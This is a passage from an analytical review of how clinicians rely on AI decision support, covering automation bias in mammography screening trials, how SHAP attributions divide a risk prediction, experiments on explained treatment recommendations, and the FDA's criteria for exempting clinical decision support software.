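The wrong suggestions in both of those experiments were artificial. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors by a commercial system from the South Korean company Lunit. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the AI, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and they tracked the readers' eye movements.

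On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader missed four or five more of them with the AI than without it. These are omission errors, which heatmaps and boxes do little to prevent.

False marks had a different effect. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions and scored them at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

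Readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6% fall seems too small to account for a loss of nearly half their sensitivity, so Pesapane goes too far in writing that the eye-tracking data explain why readers missed the cancers. Readers may well have looked at many of these cancers and decided they were harmless.

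A larger eye-tracking study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that AI improved accuracy. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which had cancer, both with and without Transpara 2.1.0. They saw a risk category for the whole examination, then clicked to reveal marks on particular regions. With AI, their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They also looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4.

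These results are compatible with Taib's. A narrower search saves time when the AI has marked the right place, but it also makes an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

One possible safeguard is to tell radiologists when a score is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that does this for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, the share of its all-clears that were right. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in ordinary screening a system that declared every woman healthy would be right about 99% of the time. The test must therefore have included far more cancers than a screening programme sees. Neither figure measures whether radiologists reject more wrong scores. Researchers in the Netherlands have instead simulated a rule, similar to CoDoC, under which AI decides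 the cases it is confident about and two radiologists read the rest, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports.

### How the mix of cases changes judgement

If a programme uses scores to sort mammograms, some radiologists will read lists with many more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied the effect of such a list, and then of adding AI. The mammograms came from 758 women at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists, who did not know this proportion, carried out double reading and consensus discussions without AI, then repeated the process at least six weeks later with Lunit's Insight MMG, which flagged examinations that scored 40 or more out of 100.

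| | Cancers recalled (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists probably sensed that cancer was common in this set of cases and became quicker to recall women. Using the AI then shifted their decisions back towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. On its own, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, at a threshold set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

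With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. Some of these changes would have happened in any second reading, but across individual readings, the radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. In about a third of the withdrawals, the woman had cancer. The radiologists deferred to the AI more often on subtle signs, such as a distortion of the breast tissue, than on obvious ones.

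The exact figures don't apply to real screening, where no programme recalls a third of healthy women. But they show that the choice of threshold can shift the radiologist's own standard for recalling a woman.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI scores in live screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara 1.7.0. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

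The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the screen with the images, so they knew it before they made a decision. They first read the images without marks. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, they then looked at marks on suspicious regions, each with its own score. Lower-scoring examinations had no marks, to limit distraction and false positives. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in the region. A flag identified the most suspicious 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the AI was obviously wrong.

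Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" rather than shield radiologists from it. Radiologists would be less likely to recall a healthy woman if the score was low, and less likely to miss a cancer if it was high.

An analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how sharply the scores separated the AI group. A further 306 women had no score.

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
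|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, which cover the two years after screening. The table combines them with the detection figures in Healio's *Q&A* (2025).

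| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers with only 7 more false positives, a striking result for a method that needs little more than half the readings. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did.

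The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding extra cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The extra cancers may include some that would have caused trouble years later and some that never would have. The next screening round should help to distinguish them.

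Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way.

### Why a better programme can still have misled readers

The improvement in MASAI does not contradict the experiments with wrong advice. In an invented example, the AI gives 800 of 1,000 cancers a score of 10. The example's overall results are close to those of the trial.

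| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cancers with a score of 10 | 640 | 744 |
| 200 cancers with a lower score | 100 | 60 |
| All 1,000 cancers | 740 (74.0%) | 804 (80.4%) |

The programme finds 64 more cancers, although low scores cause radiologists to miss 40 that they would otherwise have found.

Lång and colleagues wrote in their safety analysis that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate had not changed. But that rate can reveal only mistakes in which healthy women are recalled because of a high score. If a radiologist clears a woman with cancer because of a low score, the mistake shows up later as an interval cancer. Researchers need to count interval cancers separately for each score to detect a pattern of such mistakes.

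A comparison with Norway offers slight reassurance. Norwegian radiologists, who never saw scores, found 2.7% of their screen-detected cancers in examinations that Transpara later scored from 1 to 7. In MASAI's safety analysis, the figure was 2.5%, even though only one radiologist read each of those mammograms and knew its score. If low scores had made the Swedish radiologists careless, the figure might have been much lower. But 2.5% is only six cancers, and the two programmes used different mammography machines and screened women of different ages.

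The trial also can't separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of sorting mammograms by score, because the AI group differed from the other group in several ways. Most of its mammograms had one reader instead of two, the readers saw scores and sometimes marks, the high-risk worklist contained far more cancers than usual, and there was an instruction about the top 1%. Single reading tends to find fewer cancers, so something else must have more than made up for that. It could have been the marks, the scores, closer attention to the high-risk list, or all of them together.

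In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says her team is now running the same AI on the mammograms of women in the standard group. The team can then compare radiologists who saw a particular score with radiologists who didn't. The comparison will be most informative for examinations that scored 10, since two radiologists read them in both groups, though the marks and the instruction will complicate it. For lower scores, it will mix the effects of seeing the score and of having only one reader. A trial could isolate the score's effect by sorting every mammogram the same way but hiding the scores from half the readers.

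### Cancers the AI flagged and radiologists dismissed

Radiologists can also give a correct warning too little weight. The Norwegian data suggest how much they might gain from heeding more of them. Of the 305 interval cancers, 122 had scored 10, and neither radiologist had flagged anything on 99 of those 122 mammograms. The radiologists never saw the scores, so they missed these opportunities without dismissing any warnings.

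ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested how radiologists respond to such warnings. Two radiologists and Lunit's Insight MMG each assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women, and a consensus meeting discussed any that one of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what happened next. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

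| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI had flagged, the radiologists at the meeting recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist had flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about 5. They gave more weight to a colleague's suspicion than to the AI's, even though they found about twice as many cancers among the mammograms flagged by the AI.

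This looks like underreliance, but it doesn't prove that radiologists at the meetings dismissed many cancers. They may have picked out the few AI flags with visible signs of disease and correctly rejected the rest. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to count interval cancers among the women whose flags were dismissed, which would show whether the meetings ruled out many cancers.

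The same question arises in MASAI for the examinations with the top 1% of scores. In the safety analysis, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group and found cancer in 136 of those recalled. They cleared the other 301, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false positives. Lång's team is reviewing the trial's interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms.

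## Explained risk predictions from health records

Models that predict sepsis or low blood oxygen use named measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, so their explanations should be easier for a doctor to check than a heatmap.

### From measurements to a risk

Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery, is a typical example. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained it on records of about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals, as described in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; journal version 2018). At each moment in an operation, Prescience summarizes the monitor's readings as numbers, such as a running average of breath size. These numbers and facts like age and weight make up its roughly 3,900 inputs.

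The inputs pass through 1,242 decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether recent breaths were shallow, and ends in a small positive or negative number. If z is the sum of these numbers,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of −2.2 gives a risk of 10%, and −1.4 gives about 20%. Nobody can follow 1,242 trees at once, so Prescience summarises them in a feature attribution.

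### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

Many attributions use **Shapley values**, often calculated with a method called SHAP. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In medicine, the amount to divide is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a 15% risk when the average is 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1.

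An input's effect usually depends on what else the model knows, so Shapley values average over every order in which the model could learn the inputs. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where M is the number of inputs, f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose a sepsis model uses only heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For one patient, with invented numbers, it predicts:

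| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fast heart rate only | 14% |
| High lactate only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

With two inputs, there are two possible orders, and each gets a weight of one half. Heart rate adds 4 percentage points if it enters the model first and 20 if it enters second, so its contribution is the average, 12. Lactate adds 10 or 26, so its contribution is 18. The two contributions add up to the full 30-point rise from 10% to 40%.

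Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the whole difference, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never changes the prediction gets zero, and an input's contribution to the sum of two models is the sum of its contributions to each.

The result still doesn't show how the two inputs interact. Separately, they would add 4 and 10 points, so the other 16 come from their combination. The formula gives each input half of those 16 points, so a doctor looking at the chart can't tell that a fast heart rate matters mainly because the patient's lactate is high.

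Each feature's contribution also depends on whom the patient is compared with. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) describes attributions as dividing the difference between a patient's risk and a reference individual's risk among the features. Age may add several points to an 80-year-old's risk when the reference is an average patient, but nothing when it is another 80-year-old, even though her predicted risk is the same in both cases.

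Software also has to approximate the formula, because 30 inputs can form more than a billion sets. To estimate what Prescience would predict without a particular input, Lundberg's team replaced it with typical values from other patients. This can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

Prescience shows each factor's contribution as a multiplier of the odds. In one example, a high body mass index multiplies the odds of low oxygen by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else combined by 1.2. Together, they make the odds about 2.4 times normal.

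### Why a large contribution is not a treatment target

Shapley values describe how the model's prediction depends on its inputs. They don't show what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed one of those inputs. In the invented sepsis example, lactate contributes 18 points, but a drug that only removed lactate from the blood would lower the prediction without treating the infection.

Treating an attribution as a cause could be dangerous. Prescience predicted a higher risk for some patients who were breathing a high concentration of oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been at higher risk for reasons the data did not fully capture. An anaesthetist who took the oxygen setting for the cause might turn it down and deprive the patient of needed oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues also found a higher risk when patients breathed out little carbon dioxide, but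 say that this may reflect lung disease or how the patient was ventilated.

The model also learned from patients whose doctors were treating them. Lundberg and colleagues point out that it predicts the risk of low oxygen under standard care, not the risk if the anaesthetist did nothing. A low predicted risk may therefore mean that doctors usually intervene successfully, as they did for the asthmatics with pneumonia.

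A measurement's small contribution to a prediction doesn't rule it out as a cause either. If a record contains the same measurement twice and the model uses both copies equally, the explanation assigns each copy half of their combined contribution.

Some researchers also interpret these explanations causally. Lundberg and colleagues note that drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for 20% of Prescience's predictions, and infer that many of the predicted episodes may be preventable. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, credit SHAP with "identifying modifiable intraoperative targets". To know whether changing a setting helps, researchers would need evidence of the change's effect, ideally from a randomised trial.

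In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated this format 4.2 out of 5, and one praised it as actionable guidance for counselling patients. But the calculation behind such a statement shows only that the model would predict a lower risk for someone with lower cholesterol. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful, treating its SHAP rankings as specific to the model and as a source of hypotheses.

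### Anaesthetists and low blood oxygen

Lundberg's team replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk of low oxygen before 198 operations and at 523 moments during surgery. Each anaesthetist used Prescience for about half the cases. The table gives the AUC.

| | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
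| In the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the explanations may not have contributed to it. Everyone who had help saw both the predicted risk and the reasons for it, and an anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the risk would have done better than the assisted group. When the anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, which suggests that the reasons did not help them recognise its mistakes.

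The team also made the task more clear-cut than it is in real surgery. For the predictions during operations, they kept only moments when blood oxygen had been at 95% or more for ten minutes and then either fell clearly or stayed high. They estimate that Prescience could help American anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year. This assumes that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with Prescience, which a test of five people watching recordings can't establish.

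### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the advice. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The recommendations were simulated, and a third of them were wrong. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 or 1 (the best choice).

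Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three types: an uninformative statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, a list of four influential features from the patient's history, or prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Without any recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.357.

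| Average score | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and no explanation brought their accuracy back to its unaided level. Clinicians scored lowest with the list of features, but this score was significantly lower only than their score with no recommendation. A rough 95% interval for the effect of adding the list to a wrong recommendation runs from 0.10 points worse to 0.03 points better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feature lists increase overreliance, and no evidence that they reduce it.

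On these point estimates, the list beats a plain recommendation only if the AI is right more than about 92% of the time. This threshold is far higher than those for boxes and heatmaps on X-rays because here the list barely helped when the advice was correct. Clinicians did not follow much of the correct advice in any format. They would have averaged 0.667 if they had always copied the simulated AI.

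Careless answers may explain part of this underreliance. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and paid them with a gift card. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking at random among the 24 scored drugs.

### Doses for sepsis in intensive care

Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician, a research system, sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it links to the best survival in past records.

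In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each. For each case, the doctors saw either nothing extra, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses and the features that had mattered most. The table shows how far their doses differed from those of doctors who saw nothing extra.

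| | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation shifted the doses doctors chose, but adding an explanation didn't shift them further. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without the explanation, so they may not have spent long on it. Some said afterwards that the features made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice, which is another reason to distrust studies that only ask clinicians what they find useful.

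The experiment can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad doses, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. Many of the same researchers then tested obviously unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors treating a mannequin in a simulated ward changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 doctors who saw invented recommendations with four explanations on the same screen.

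Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, fixing their gaze on it an average of 962 times per scenario, compared with 704 when the advice was safe. The average number of times they looked at an explanation rose from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but this difference could be due to chance, and the team acknowledges that 19 doctors were too few to tell. Doctors seem to have recognized an alarming dose from the dose itself. An explanation would be more useful for a dose that looks reasonable but is wrong for the patient.

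### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud as they used a version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician treated four patients, first without AI and then with a plain recommendation, a recommendation with a SHAP chart, and a recommendation with ranked alternatives. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

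Clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and said it increased their confidence more, when it showed a SHAP chart than when it gave a plain recommendation. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. This is a difference of two decisions out of 24 per display.

Agreement with the AI poorly described what many clinicians did. Seven ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or giving fluids now and waiting a couple of hours before starting the vasopressor. One clinician was willing to let the AI set the exact quantity of fluid once its general plan matched the clinician's own.

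Overreliance and underreliance are harder to measure when clinicians adopt only part of a recommendation. A clinician who gives the recommended fluids but postpones the vasopressor has neither followed nor rejected the advice, and the AI never recommended the resulting treatment. That treatment may well be better, because she can use information the AI lacks. Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid was likely to help.

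Another problem was that the chart showed which measurements had put the patient in her group, but the clinicians wanted to know why patients in that group should get a particular treatment. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should lead to fluids instead of a vasopressor, and rejected the advice. The objection was sensible, but the chart couldn't have resolved it even if the recommendation was right.

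### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

If clinicians use explanations, false ones should change their decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested this with a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations use a variant of Shapley values that shows the effects of pairs of inputs separately. In the invented sepsis example, a chart of these values would show 4 points for heart rate, 10 for lactate and 16 for their combination.

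Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's suggested dose in the second, and saw both its suggested dose and its explanation in the third. Three specialists had set the reference doses.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
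| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The researchers conclude that the dose alone contributed little to accuracy and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, a sharper contrast than the figures support. Showing the dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, but the combined reduction was. Clinicians also saw the explanations last, on their third look at the same cases.

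In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that each contribution appeared beside the wrong input. They left the AI's dose unchanged and didn't tell the clinicians. The AI's help became less beneficial and in places harmful, most clearly among junior doctors. The paper's text doesn't quantify this effect.

The result suggests that clinicians read the explanations, which was in doubt because adding an explanation changed almost nothing in other trials. But ten cases and eight clinicians provide at most 80 decisions, and a few unusual patients could have produced much of the effect. The benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less sure of her dose after noticing that the reasons were nonsense could have lowered the score.

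The test also does not show that true explanations help clinicians reject wrong doses, because the researchers changed the explanations but not the advice. They checked that no shuffled item described a plausible but rare case, so the shuffled explanations should have been easier to dismiss than those of a model that had learned a believable mistake.

A different problem is that the "true" explanations may not match the dosing model's calculation. After specialists reviewed early versions, engineers added rules that forced the explanations to agree with medical knowledge, but they didn't change the model. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved and his blood sugar had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which is medically wrong, so the rules reversed it. But if the model had treated the combination that way, the original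 explanation was faithful to the model and the corrected one hid a fault. Experts judged 74% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they checked the items against medical knowledge, not the model's calculation.

### Charts or sentences

Clinicians generally like attribution charts, but not all of them know what the numbers mean. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Others wanted the chart to show normal ranges. The units can also confuse people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes a patient whose contributions add up to −0.1915, which it expresses both as a drop of about 19 percentage points and as a risk about 36% lower than average.

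Several developers have therefore turned attributions into clinical language. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that analyses clinical text, five clinicians rated how well each explanation format matched the way they understood symptoms. Charts of individual words scored 2.0 out of 7, and a graph with a short narrative scored 6.0. *NEURON* (2026) compared SHAP output with narratives that a language model wrote from it. The narratives scored 0.81 on measures meant to reflect what people need from an explanation, compared with 0.56 for SHAP. The inputs they mentioned made up 94% of the total attribution.

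These scores show that sentences are easier to understand, but not that they help clinicians catch errors. In the imaging experiments, people also often preferred written explanations, which led them to follow more wrong advice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which clinicians mainly wanted explanations to be clinically plausible, while developers cared more about whether the model was interpretable. A fluent narrative can easily sound plausible even when the prediction is wrong.

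Jacobs's experiment comes closer to testing decisions. When the recommendations were wrong, clinicians scored 0.327 if they saw prescribing rules and 0.262 if they saw a list of features. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and wording alone can't explain it because the rules contained medical knowledge that the list lacked. Still, a psychiatrist can check a rule about insomnia against her patient without having to guess why insomnia matters, as she would if it only appeared in a list.

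Explanations written as sentences may also encourage readers to mistake attributions for causes. "Shallow breathing raised this patient's risk" sounds like a diagnosis, but the attribution shows only that shallow breathing raised the model's prediction.

### When clinicians have to open the explanation

Most experiments show the explanation automatically, but in a working hospital clinicians may have to open it themselves. At Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, where the insulin system has been in use since December 2022, clinicians see the system's ten main reasons only if they click "Expand explanation". The study doesn't report how often they do.

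Published counts of how often staff read explanations of sepsis alerts are hard to find. The nearest figure comes from *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, in which 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at optional SHAP explanations of their rosters after an hour's training. Nurses have a personal interest in their own shifts and can read about them at leisure, so the share may be lower for alerts on a busy ward. With Epic's second model, staff deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis they find. If each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, that is 7 to 12 minutes of reading per case.

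An explanation could still help doctors see whether an alert adds to what they already know. Sivaraman and colleagues note that early warnings of sepsis have tended not to change treatment or outcomes, perhaps because they often give doctors no information that is both new and useful. If an attribution shows that an alert is based mainly on an order for antibiotics, the doctor knows that it reflects a colleague's suspicion. Lundberg and colleagues make a similar argument for showing anaesthetists when a prediction depends on their own actions.

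Letting clinicians choose whether to open an explanation also affects which mistakes it can prevent. Chanda's team tracked dermatologists' eyes and found that they looked hardest when they disagreed with the AI. Clinicians may open explanations for the same reason. Suppose a ward gets 100 false alerts, and without explanations its doctors would dismiss 60 and act on the other 40. They open the explanation for 45 of the alerts they doubt and 5 of those they believe. Even if every explanation they read exposed the error, they would avoid only 5 of the 40 mistakes. An experiment that put the same explanation on every screen could suggest that it prevents all 40.

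## What medical-device regulators ask developers to disclose

American law gives developers a reason to explain their software even if clinicians rarely open the explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical decision support is not a medical device, so developers can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria for this exemption. The developer must intend the software to:

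1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline
3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional
4. let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

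Criterion 4 resembles the argument that a doctor who can see the reasons for advice can judge it for herself. But the criterion concerns the developer's intention, so a tool that displays its reasons may still be exempt even if every doctor on a ward accepts its advice without reading them. The FDA doesn't check an exempt tool's accuracy before doctors use it, which is far from what London recommends. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether Criterion 4 was workable and whether software could explain its advice in terms a doctor understands.

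### How the FDA's reading has changed since 2022

In 2022, the FDA issued its first final interpretation of the criteria, under which software was a device if it gave one specific answer, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease or supported an urgent decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the law.

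The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The current version, corrected on 29 January, is not binding but describes for developers how the FDA intends to apply the law.

The FDA still considers that software fails Criterion 3 if it gives a single specific answer. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. These are some of the FDA's examples:

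| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart attacks and similar events | Future risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Drafting a radiology report | Suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's own findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Choosing care for back pain | Chronic pain | Acute pain after an injury |
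| Predicting death after a lung transplant | Risk at 90 days and one year | Risk during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |

Another example is software that suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results when the alternatives are highly improbable. This makes sense if the software's probability estimates are accurate. But if it gives a wrong diagnosis a very high probability, it will rate the right one as improbable, and the doctor will see only the wrong one.

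The FDA otherwise prefers lists of options, which it regards as supporting a doctor's judgement instead of replacing it. The experiment with GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when GPT-4 gave a ranked list than when it gave a single answer.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. Sheppard Mullin also takes into account that, a day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. More tools can now avoid FDA review, but the legal test of independent review has not changed since 2016.

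### What counts as an independent review

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

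The FDA wants developers to write these disclosures in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary, and to show the most useful information first. It also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to guideline criteria.

One FDA example of inadequate disclosure is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The software still fails Criterion 4 because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, show that the test data were independent of the training data, or name the main variables behind each recommendation.

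The other tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because doctors can't read the full studies or see which ones best match their patient. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, a simple list of features did not protect clinicians from wrong antidepressant advice. Showing the full studies might work better, but a psychiatrist would need time to read them.

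The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device, however well the developer explains it. The experiment with tumour-cell estimates offers some support for the concern about time pressure, since pathologists relied slightly more on the AI when they faced a countdown.

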